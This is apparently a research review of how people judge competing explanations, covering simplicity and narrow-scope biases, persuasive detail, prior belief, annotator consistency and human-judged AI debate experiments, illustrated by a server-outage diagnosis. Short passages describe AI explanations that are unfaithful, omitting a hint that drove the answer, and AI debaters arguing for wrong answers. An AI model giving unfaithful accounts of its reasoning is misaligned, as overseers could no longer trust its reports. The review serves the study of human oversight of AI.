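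Suppose a single fault is ten times as likely as a pair of faults before anybody looks at the records. If the single fault would produce the recorded pattern of errors 5 percent of the time and the pair would produce it 80 percent of the time, the odds of the single fault against the pair become 10 × 5/80, or 0.625. The pair is now more likely, although the single fault is still simpler.

People do not always prefer simpler explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults, who read one simple and one complex explanation. They favoured the simple one most strongly when, as in the alien disease example, the choice was between a single cause and two causes that each produced a separate effect. The preference was modest when the two causes worked together to produce a single effect, and under other conditions people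 preferred the complex explanation. A judge's preference for simplicity can therefore depend on how the alternatives are set up, and a result about alien diseases may not hold for a chain of events in a server room.

The definition of simplicity also matters. Lombrozo measures it by the number of causes in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add two other measures, the length of the description and the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and warn that different measures can rank the same explanations differently. For example, an explanation with one cause may take longer to describe than one with two familiar faults.

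### Effects that nobody has checked

Suppose that a bad update would leave errors in both the website's log and the payments log, while a full disk would leave them only in the website's log. The manager has found errors in the website's log but can't open the payments log until morning. If the two causes are equally common and always leave these errors, they are still equally likely, because either would have produced the errors the manager has seen. Experiments suggest that most people would choose the disk.

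Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, call an explanation's unobserved effects its latent scope. Their participants had to work out which spell had caused a patient's symptoms. One spell caused lumps and spots, and another caused lumps, spots and bumps. The patient had lumps, but nobody knew whether the patient also had spots or bumps. When 30 people typed their own answers to problems of this kind, 72 percent of the answers favoured the spell with fewer effects and 7 percent favoured the other. In another version, 26 people were told that both spells were equally common and had to pick one. They picked the spell with fewer effects 80 percent of the time.

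Another 25 people judged diseases when some blood tests had not come back. They rated the narrower disease more likely (0.85 versus 0.40 on a scale from −3 to +3). Changing how common the diseases were, from half as common to twice as common, had no reliable effect on the ratings.

The same preference appeared with more ordinary events, though the evidence is weaker. People had to explain, for example, why George dyed his hair black and then shaved his head. They could choose a narrow explanation, such as that he didn't like the colour, or a broad one, such as that he was having a mid-life crisis. Across ten puzzling events, 37 people chose the narrow explanations 64 percent of the time. But Khemlani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the narrow explanations may have been more probable.

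One proposed reason is that people guess at the missing evidence. Payments logs contain no errors on most nights, so the manager assumes that this one doesn't either and rules out the update. This is a mistake because most nights don't have outages. If updates cause half of the outages that leave errors in the website's log, then half of those outages also leave errors in the payments log.

Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, thinks that much of the preference is sensible. If the payments log had been full of errors, somebody might well have told the manager. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the manager would have heard about such errors by now. The manager would then certainly have heard nothing if the disk was the cause, but would have only a 50 percent chance of having heard nothing if it was the update. If the two causes were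 equally likely to begin with, the disk is now twice as likely as the update, and the manager is right to prefer it.

Stephan ran six experiments with 2,200 people in total. Which explanation they preferred depended on how easily somebody would have noticed the missing effect if it had been there. The bias was weak at best when people could answer that both explanations were equally likely, and only a fraction of participants seemed to reason fallaciously.

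Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The latent scope bias*, replied with a review of 44 studies, including Stephan's, most of which found a preference for the narrower explanation. Even children of four and five showed it. In two new experiments with 92 and 95 people, participants again wrote their own answers. On the relevant problems, 55 and 62 percent of answers named the narrower explanation, and only 8 and 6 percent named the broader one. About a third were correctly noncommittal, such as "both" or "we can't be sure".

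When it comes to comparing explanations, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Forcing a choice turns even a slight preference into a definite answer, so the judge should be able to answer "undecided". But allowing that answer isn't enough, since more than half of the written answers named the narrower explanation even when nobody had forced a choice. Stephan's scale explicitly offered "equally likely", which may have reminded people that they could give that answer.

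The preference for the narrower explanation is most harmful if it stops the manager from checking the payments log. Errors there would rule out the disk, and a clean log would rule out the update. The update is less appealing because it predicts errors in the log, but that prediction also makes it easy to test. In one of the reviewed studies, people who preferred the narrower explanation went on to make predictions as if it were certain, and a manager who did the same would see no reason to check the log.

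### Technical detail and length

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Each kind came with or without some neuroscience that added nothing to the reader's understanding. The first experiment had 81 novices.

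Adding neuroscience made the explanations more satisfying to novices, especially when the explanation was bad. Experts were not persuaded by it, and according to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they thought it made the good explanations worse. Unlike an expert, an operations manager often can't tell which details matter.

An explanation of the outage could have the same fault. "The site went down because the application layer entered a non-responsive state" sounds more informative than "the site went down because it stopped responding", but means the same thing. A manager can check for this by asking the engineer to restate the explanation in ordinary words.

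In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) came closer to the judge's task by having 255 people compare a good and a bad explanation directly. People generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any mention of the brain had this effect, even without jargon. Seeing the two side by side therefore helps people recognise a circular explanation, but one irrelevant reference to the brain can cancel the benefit.

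The effect may not be specific to neuroscience. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found it in several sciences when an explanation referred to smaller parts or more basic processes. For example, people preferred explanations of biological phenomena that mentioned irrelevant chemistry, a result that *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) cites as its starting point. This preference is often reasonable, because chemistry explains a great deal of biology, and non-experts who can't follow the details may take them as a sign that the writer knows the subject. But the preference misleads people when the writer has added the details only to impress them.

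In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the effect in three preregistered online experiments with materials and procedures similar or identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists thought and may be changing over time. A decade of headlines about the brain could well have made readers harder to impress, though the experiments don't establish this.

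The evidence that pictures of brains make explanations more persuasive is even weaker. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little evidence that brain images are unusually persuasive. They point out that the 2008 study, which people sometimes cite for the power of brain images, didn't use any. They also argue that a brain image can legitimately persuade people because it contains information.

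People also tend to find longer explanations more satisfying. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found this in an experiment with 322 people, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites other studies with the same result. It also cites evidence that people like explanations that include more causal factors and explanations that give a phenomenon an empty label. For example, calling the outage a "cascade event" could make an explanation more attractive, even though the label explains nothing.

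Longer explanations can be better. A useful explanation of the outage has to connect the backup program to the full disk and the full disk to the missing records, and a one-line version would leave the manager to fill in the gaps. Extra detail also gives critics more to check. They could find that the disk was not 96 percent full, but "resources were under pressure" is hard to refute. Length is a reasonable clue to quality only when each added sentence makes a claim that somebody could check, because otherwise the writer can add sentences without the risk of being proved wrong.

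People can prefer both longer and simpler explanations, because Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, while the length experiments concerned the amount of text. A long explanation that names a single cause could appeal to people for both reasons.

### Prior belief

People's existing opinions may affect how they assess an argument. In two experiments, Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive if the result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study if it didn't. This might explain some of the uneven results with neuroscience, if the technical detail impresses mainly people who welcome the conclusion.

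Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann compared how much people's beliefs and the quality of an argument affect their ratings of it. Participants said how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated an argument for each. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones relied on flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with the conclusion mattered about three times as much, according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025).

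In a later experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann used self-contradictory arguments. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions had essentially the same sentences in a different order, but opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Since the evidence was nearly identical, the difference in ratings must have come mostly from the conclusion.

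Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, repeated the comparison with 112 Americans and 75-word arguments. On a six-point scale, good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Ratings also rose by 0.20 for each point of belief in the claim on a seven-point scale, so people who found a claim extremely true rated the argument for it about 1.2 points higher than people who found it extremely false. By these averages, a self-contradictory argument for a claim someone firmly believes would score about half a point higher than a good argument for a claim they firmly reject.

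The comparison between quality and belief depends on the range of each that the experimenters chose. Quality would have looked more important if the worst arguments had been worse, and belief would have looked less important if participants had held milder opinions. The claims were also about politics, where people have strong views and often no agreed answer exists. Most managers probably care less about disks than voters do about abortion, though a manager who approved the update has a reason to care. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, also found that belief had an influence in two experiments on immigration with 840 British adults, so the influence isn't limited to American politics.

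Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues suspected that an argument people agree with reminds them of other evidence on the same side, which makes the argument seem stronger. If so, people should more often say they recognise statements that support their views, whether or not they had read them. A surprise memory test did not show this pattern across all the arguments, so such reminders could not explain the ratings.

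Using prior beliefs can be rational. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have argued that in a Bayesian account, prior belief should affect how convincing an argument is. Suppose long experience makes the manager 90 percent sure that the update caused the outage, and an engineer who is right 80 percent of the time blames either the update or the disk. If the engineer blames the update, there is a 97 percent chance that this is correct. If the engineer blames the disk, the chance is only 31 percent, so the manager should trust the same engineer less in that case.

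This defence applies to judging whether a conclusion is true. The participants only had to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and agreeing with a contradictory argument doesn't make it consistent. A judge who confuses the two questions may also count the same belief twice. Suppose the manager starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the update was to blame, and the engineer's evidence favours the disk by 4 to 1. The odds should fall to 9 to 4, or a 69 percent chance that it was the update. If the manager first discounts the evidence to 2 to 1 because it supports the "wrong" explanation, the odds fall only to 9 to 2, or an 82 percent chance. After several such arguments, the manager may still blame the update when the evidence at full strength would have pointed to the disk.

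Deans-Browne and Singmann suspected that stating a belief might prompt people to use it when rating arguments, so in their second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before giving their own opinions. The results were about the same, so rating the arguments first doesn't seem to help. Hearing both sides argue may do more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 percent, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6 percent.

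## How consistently people compare the same items

Preferences for simple or familiar explanations influence a person's choices in the same direction every time. Choices also vary, and researchers measure how much by repeating a comparison on another day, in the opposite order or with another person. They can also ask for several linked comparisons and check whether the answers contradict each other. Most of these measurements come from people comparing AI-written answers, images or school essays, and only a few come from people comparing explanations.

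### The same judge again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people read two AI responses to the same query and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" verdicts were so unstable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test AI models.

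The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 percent. A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a change, which makes slight preferences look less consistent than they would if people had to choose one item. If people had a settled favourite in every pair and picked it 80 percent of the time, they would make the same choice both times in 68 percent of cases, by the formula for two independent judges.

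How consistently a person judges repeated pairs limits how accurate they can be, just as agreement between two judges does. If every pair has a right answer, someone who changes 32 percent of their verdicts can be right at most 84 percent of the time, and may be right far less often. But when people are asked which response they would rather receive, there may be no right answer, so a different verdict may only mean that they changed their mind.

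Three days is also short enough for some people to remember what they said. LLM judges don't have this problem, since researchers can ask the same question twice from a clean start. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) tested six models this way in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*. The least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 116 of 438 repeats in one set of comparisons. The three most consistent almost never changed their verdicts on mathematics and science questions, but changed them on 3 to 9 percent of open-ended ones, and consistency fell most when the two answers were close in quality. If people are similar, a repeat test on easy pairs will overstate their consistency on hard ones.

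### The same pair in reversed order

One way to look for a position effect is to count how often people choose the first item. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no overall bias towards the first or the second response. But if half the judges favour the first and half favour the second, the totals balance even though order affects all of them. A stronger test is to show each pair in both orders and check whether the verdicts match.

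The same paper also found that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses at least twice. A manager who keeps switching between the two reports on the outage will probably reach a verdict that a colleague would not share.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the stronger test. Its test suite, SAGE, is mainly for LLM judges, but 20 graduate students also compared answers to a sample of 50 questions. Each question has six AI-written answers, which make 15 pairs. In the easy sets, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard sets, a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six, so the answers were much closer in quality. The students averaged 7.3 minutes per easy comparison and 10.4 minutes per hard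 one.

SAGE's first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two answers are presented in the opposite order. A verdict is stable if the same answer wins in both orders or if both comparisons end in a tie. The students' instability was 14.5% on the easy sets and 33.2% on the hard ones.

Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people so that nobody could answer from memory, so these figures do not separate the effect of order from ordinary disagreement. If the manager reads about the update first and blames the update, while the deputy reads about the disk first and blames the disk, both may favour whatever they read first, or they may simply disagree about the outage. The instability score is the same in either case. It is safer to treat the figures as agreement between two people who saw a pair in opposite orders, which was 85.5 percent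 on the easy sets and 66.8 percent on the hard ones. To measure the effect of order, researchers would also need to know how often people agree when they see a pair in the same order. If they agreed no more often, order would have made no detectable difference.

The comparison with LLM judges is uneven for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest model in the study, had an instability of 0.250 on the hard sets, compared with 0.332 for the students. But the same model judged both orders, and a single student who did so might have been just as steady.

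With LLM judges, researchers can completely isolate the effect of order. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) set five models to give the same output whenever the input was the same, then swapped the two explanations being compared. The preferred explanation changed in 17 to 33 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Researchers can't fix people's responses this way. The nearest equivalent would be to show the same people some pairs in both orders and other pairs twice in the same order, with some weeks between viewings, and compare how often they change their minds in each case.

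As with repeats, if people reverse their verdict when the order changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but they may also give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

### Different judges on one pair

AI developers have long known that people disagree about which answer is better. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of 66 percent for AlpacaFarm and 63 percent for MT-Bench, two collections of preferences from 2023. More recent figures are not clearly higher. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides and asked people which of two attempts was better. Independent annotators agreed 59.1 percent of the time on the 154 pairs that more than one person judged.

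People could also call the two attempts a tie, and 1,280 of the 4,270 verdicts were ties. If the 59.1 percent agreement rate counts a tie as a third verdict, chance agreement is about 34 percent and kappa is a little under 0.4. If it includes only pairs on which both people picked a side, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is less than 0.2. Fan and colleagues also had people mark each tie as a shared success or a shared failure, a distinction the outage loop needs.

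Agreement depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the people comparing them. Fan and colleagues also had an LLM judge score every slide out of 100. When two slides' scores differed by less than two points, the LLM judge and the human annotator favoured the same slide 47 percent of the time. When the scores differed by at least ten points, they did so 87 percent of the time. A researcher could therefore raise or lower agreement by changing how many close pairs the study contains.

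In Casu and colleagues' study of what people disagree about, six people compared the same 120 pairs of AI answers. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the others than they did among themselves. The remaining five had an alpha of .47. Leaving out the least typical judge makes agreement look better, and without an answer key nobody can tell whether that judge was wrong.

In 63 percent of the remaining disagreements, one person had declared a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of .68. People seem to differ more in how large a difference they need to see before choosing than in which answer they prefer. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic judgements from experts, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so 25.7 percent of the time. Annotators who declared more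 ties agreed less with the group, and the paper presents this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. Cautious annotators might also agree less because the group ranking contains few ties.

In the outage loop, this kind of disagreement matters in practice because the company looks for a third explanation when there is a tie. Of two managers who both lean slightly towards the disk, one could buy storage while the other calls in a network engineer. Asking them for probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did in their debates, would show how close their views are. Answers of 50 and 55 percent are nearly the same, but they would look like a disagreement if the managers could only answer "undecided" or "the disk".

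People agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. Annotators also used the five-point rating scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of ones and fives ranged from 10 to 81 percent. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed more often when they compared captions directly than when the researchers inferred the comparisons from their ratings. Both results support Christiano's preference for comparisons.

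Very high agreement can mean little when people give almost every item the same verdict, as with the managers who nearly always blame the update. Two people checked 200 pairs for *PairPref* (2026) and agreed on 99.5 percent of them, but kappa was zero because one of them gave every pair the same verdict. These figures don't show whether either person would recognise an exception.

If each pair had a right answer, annotators who agreed 59.1 percent of the time on reconstructed figures could be right at most about 80 percent of the time on average. The limit is about the same for the two managers who agreed on 60 percent of outages.

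### Chains of comparisons

SAGE's second measure, the weak total order violation, is the smallest number of verdicts on a question that would have to change for all of them to fit into one ranking, with ties allowed. If the manager judges each pair in both orders, the cycle of update over disk, disk over switch and switch over update consists of six verdicts. Reversing one pair breaks the cycle and changes two verdicts, so the score is 2.

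With six answers to a question, there are 30 verdicts. The students' results were:

| | Easy sets | Hard sets |
|---|---|---|
| Instability (share of 15 pairs) | 0.145 | 0.332 |
| Ordering violations (changes per 30 verdicts) | 2.239 | 6.523 |
| Changes that mismatched pairs require by themselves | at least 2.2 | at least 5.0 |

The last row follows from the first, because every pair with mismatched verdicts needs at least one change. On the easy sets, these pairs account for nearly all the violations. The hard sets need about 1.5 changes per question beyond those for mismatched pairs, and some of these may be due to cycles.

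Feng and colleagues conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences transitive. But several people supplied the verdicts on each question, and a group can produce a cycle even if none of its members would. Suppose one manager ranks the update, the disk and the switch by simplicity, another by coverage and a third by fit, using the marks given earlier. If each judges a different pair, their verdicts can form the same cycle, although each manager's ranking is consistent. Measuring an individual's transitivity requires having the same person judge every pair.

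Ordering violations set a tighter limit on accuracy than mismatched pairs alone. If the six answers have a correct ranking, all correct verdicts would fit it, so at least 6.5 of the 30 verdicts on a hard question must be wrong. In that case, the students were right at most 78 percent of the time on the hard sets and 93 percent on the easy ones. Their accuracy could be lower, because a group that ranked all six answers exactly backwards would have no violations.

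In SAGE's tests of 13 LLM judges, the models with more violations also made more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.88). Those models ranged from weak to strong, so general ability may explain both. The judges became more consistent when they first wrote criteria for a question and used them for every pair. Instability fell by 16 percent and ordering violations by 11 percent, which suggests that the judges had been changing their criteria between pairs. Before reading any reports, a manager could similarly decide how much simplicity and fit should matter, though SAGE did not test this on people.

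In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) checked the consistency of each person's choices separately. Five political science students compared AI-written replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Each claim had 130 replies, or 8,385 possible pairs, and each student judged 170 of those pairs. The researchers ranked the replies for each student by wins minus losses. Each student's choices matched their own ranking 83 to 89 percent of the time.

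The students' choices matched the ranking 83 to 89 percent of the time partly because the researchers built the ranking from those same choices. Each reply appeared in only about 2.6 of a student's comparisons, so a single win could place it well above the reply it had beaten. By a rough calculation, a student who tossed a coin for every pair would still match the resulting ranking about 80 percent of the time, so the appropriate baseline is about 80 percent rather than 50. Kronfeld and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling each student's choices 1,000 times. The real choices were significantly more consistent than the shuffled ones in 34 of 45 tests, which indicates that the students were not choosing at random.

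The students' rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, averaged 0.329, compared with 0.2 for five random rankings. This is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.16 between two students' rankings. The students agreed more about which replies were convincing (0.376) than about which ones people would share (0.237). Since each ranking used so few comparisons per reply, much of the difference between students may be noise rather than taste.

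### Ranking school essays

Education researchers use comparative judgement to assess essays. Teachers read two essays at a time and say which is better instead of giving marks, and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry turns many of these verdicts into a scale. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) credit the method to Alastair Pollitt in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*.

The usual measure of reliability is the share of the spread in estimated quality that isn't due to error:

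reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared error) / variance of the estimates

If the estimates have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, reliability is 3.6/4, or 0.90. Published values are often around 0.90 or higher. When 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays, reliability was 0.97. Each essay's place on the scale combines several verdicts, whose random errors partly cancel, so this figure doesn't mean that two teachers would agree on 97 percent of pairs. Errors also partly cancelled in the reconstructed figures, where the LLM judge's average scores for ten AI systems correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking, even though individual annotators often disagreed.

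The very high figures come from an adaptive version of the method, in which a computer pairs essays that seem close in quality. The verdict on a close pair is harder to predict, so it gives more information and fewer comparisons are needed. But Bramley showed in simulations that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate the reliability figure.

Luck in the early rounds can have this effect. When two equally good essays meet in the first round, one of them has to win. Later rounds then pair winners with winners and losers with losers. If the lucky essay wins half of its later comparisons, the model rates it as equal to its strong opponents. Few later comparisons link the two groups, so there is little to correct the mistake. This stretches the scale, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. In the example above, if the variance would have been only 2 without this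 stretching, reliability should have been 1.6/2, or 0.80, instead of 0.90.

According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), these concerns led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform and employed Wheadon, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. A tournament of explanations that keeps matching winners with winners could also make small differences look large.

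Even an accurate reliability figure measures only consistency, meaning how similar the order would be if similar judges made more comparisons. If all the teachers favour long essays, they will rank the essays by length and reliability will be high.

### Choosing between machine-generated explanations

The study by Karadag and colleagues is closer to the operations manager's task because its human judges compared explanations. The explanations came from concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first describe a picture using concepts people can understand, then use those concepts to name what it shows. Each explanation listed up to five concepts that contributed most to the model's answer. Annotators saw the picture, its correct label and the explanations from two models, then said which explanation was more useful or whether they were equally good or equally bad.

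Three people judged each of 900 comparisons. After the researchers merged the two kinds of tie, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three gave the same verdict | 31.4% |
| Two of the three gave the same verdict | 56.4% |
| All three gave different verdicts | 12.1% |

Three people choosing at random among three verdicts would all agree 11 percent of the time and all differ 22 percent of the time. The figures in the table imply that two annotators agreed on about half of the comparisons. Most or all of the annotators preferred the same explanation in 68.8 percent of comparisons and declared a tie in 19.1 percent. The researchers merged "equally good" with "equally bad", so the number of those ties that were between two poor explanations is unknown.

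People chose more decisively in an experiment in *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024), partly because they had to choose. The 265 participants saw two groups of pictures, such as one of supermarkets and one of another kind of scene, and chose which of two lists of seven concepts better captured what set the first group apart. Humans wrote some of the lists, GPT-4 wrote others, and a logic-based program called ECII produced the rest.

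| Comparison | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Human or ECII | 83% |
| Human or GPT-4 | 69% |
| GPT-4 or ECII | 63% |

These shares are fairly consistent with one another. The Bradley–Terry model predicts from the second and third that people would choose the human list over ECII's 80 percent of the time, close to the actual 83 percent. But the totals don't show how consistent each participant was. Participants also couldn't declare a tie, so some of the 31 percent who chose GPT-4's list over the human one may have thought the two were equally good.

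### Preferred and faithful explanations

An explanation of a server outage is right if it names what brought the server down. An AI system's explanation of its own decision is faithful if it describes how the system reached it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them do something). When people choose the explanation they like better, they are mostly judging plausibility.

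People can hardly judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because the evidence is inside the model. In the experiment by Barua and colleagues, a simple statistical program had sorted pictures using lists of the objects in them. GPT-4 received those lists but no information about how the program had weighed the objects. Its explanations could describe the pictures very well, but they could match the program's reasons only by coincidence. Participants saw the pictures and the explanations, so they could not tell whether the two sets of reasons matched.

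People may even prefer an unfaithful explanation to a faithful one. A classifier might recognise a water bird mainly by the lake behind it. "Lake, reeds, reflection" would then be a faithful explanation but a poor description of a bird, and people would probably prefer "webbed feet, flat bill", even if the model had ignored both features. The annotators in *CBX-Bench* had to pick the explanation that better supported the picture and the model's answer, so a model whose explanation accurately gave a bad reason would tend to lose. Karadag and colleagues caution that a top rank does not prove faithfulness.

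Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing the input and checking whether the model's answer changes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a multiple-choice question about the first US president that comes with the hint "B". If deleting the hint changes the model's answer, the hint influenced it. An explanation that mentions only historical facts would then omit that influence, however convincing it sounds.

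Li and colleagues used the results of such tests, instead of human preferences, to train language models to explain themselves. The models learned to predict whether deleting part of the input would change an answer, and to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside a model. An LLM judge scored the feature descriptions by comparing them with reference descriptions that an automated method had generated. A version of Llama 3.1 scored 76 out of 100 when it described its own features, while copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5. A high score shows faithfulness only to the extent that the reference descriptions were accurate.

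## Experiments in which human judges decide AI debates

Conflicting verdicts on the same question can't all be right, so inconsistency limits how accurate judges can be. Measuring their actual accuracy requires questions with known answers. In some debate experiments, the debaters have a text that the judge hasn't read. Others use questions about science or public health, on which the judge may already hold a mistaken belief.

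### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The experiments with texts use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the events are invented, general knowledge is little help. A judge who hasn't read the story has to rely on debaters who have, just as the operations manager who can't read the server's records has to rely on engineers who can.

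Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The 194 judges chose between two answers and had 90 seconds to search the whole story. They had either the story alone, the story and the excerpts, or the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

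For about half the questions, the wrong answer was one that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with excerpts and 71.7 percent with excerpts and arguments. The order was similar on the other questions, and judges always did best with excerpts alone. So the excerpts helped, but adding arguments did not. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, at least after a while, because they didn't trust them.

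One possible reason was that the writers hadn't seen each other's arguments and so couldn't point out flaws in them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a written reply to each argument. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each verdict and let them abstain. After reading the arguments and replies, judges were right 72.2 percent of the time, wrong 20.7 percent and undecided 7.1 percent. With only the story and excerpts, they were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. The arguments and replies didn't improve accuracy, and the small drop was not statistically significant.

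The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing probably wasn't the cause. They also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, and debate can't make a judge reliable on those questions.

Michael and colleagues got better results when judges could not read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. In 91 percent of debates, judges initially gave each answer a 45 to 55 percent chance of being right. They chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates, compared with 74 percent of 96 consultancies.

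That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but consultancy was not added until June, and some participants changed over those months.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of 87 debates and 80 percent of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used and rarely responded to its opponent's points. As a consultant, it argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended the right one (74 percent).

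Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had better results with AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and 900 words, again with verified quotations. The researchers kept 21 of 30 trained judges, selecting them for agreement with the others and for the quality of their explanations rather than for accuracy. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts and were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time.

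Khan and colleagues also varied whether judges could question the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate either way. This is surprising, because a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. When judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

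### Why the later experiments succeeded

In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story themselves. They were right about 70 to 75 percent of the time without any arguments, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. The judges also had limited time and read at most one reply to each argument. Michael and colleagues used practised debaters and let the debate continue for as long as the judge wanted. Because the studies differed in several ways, it is hard to say which differences affected the results.

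The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant excerpts. Michael and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues, asked mainly whether judges do better with two advocates than with one. Neither study gave any judge the quotations without the arguments, so the quotations alone might account for much of the judges' success. One result counts against this, since human consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two human debaters combined, but their judges were right less often. The quotations could still explain that difference, because a lying consultant picks only those that support the lie, whereas both sides pick them in a debate. A direct test would give judges both sides' quotations without commentary.

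Judges in the successful debates were also about as accurate as people who can look at the story themselves. In the two-turn experiment, judges who had the story and excerpts but no arguments, and who didn't abstain, were right 81 percent of the time. The figure was 84 percent in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, though the people and questions were different. Debate would therefore be a poor substitute for five minutes with the server's records if the manager could read them. It is more useful when the records are too long or too technical for the manager to search.

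### Longer debates

Michael and colleagues let judges prolong a debate, but at a price:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who raises the probability of the right answer from 70 to 80 percent gains 0.19 points, enough to offset the points deducted for almost four more rounds. A judge who favors the wrong answer and lowers the probability of the right one from 30 to 20 percent loses almost 0.6 points. The judges' pay didn't depend on their scores, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average scores.

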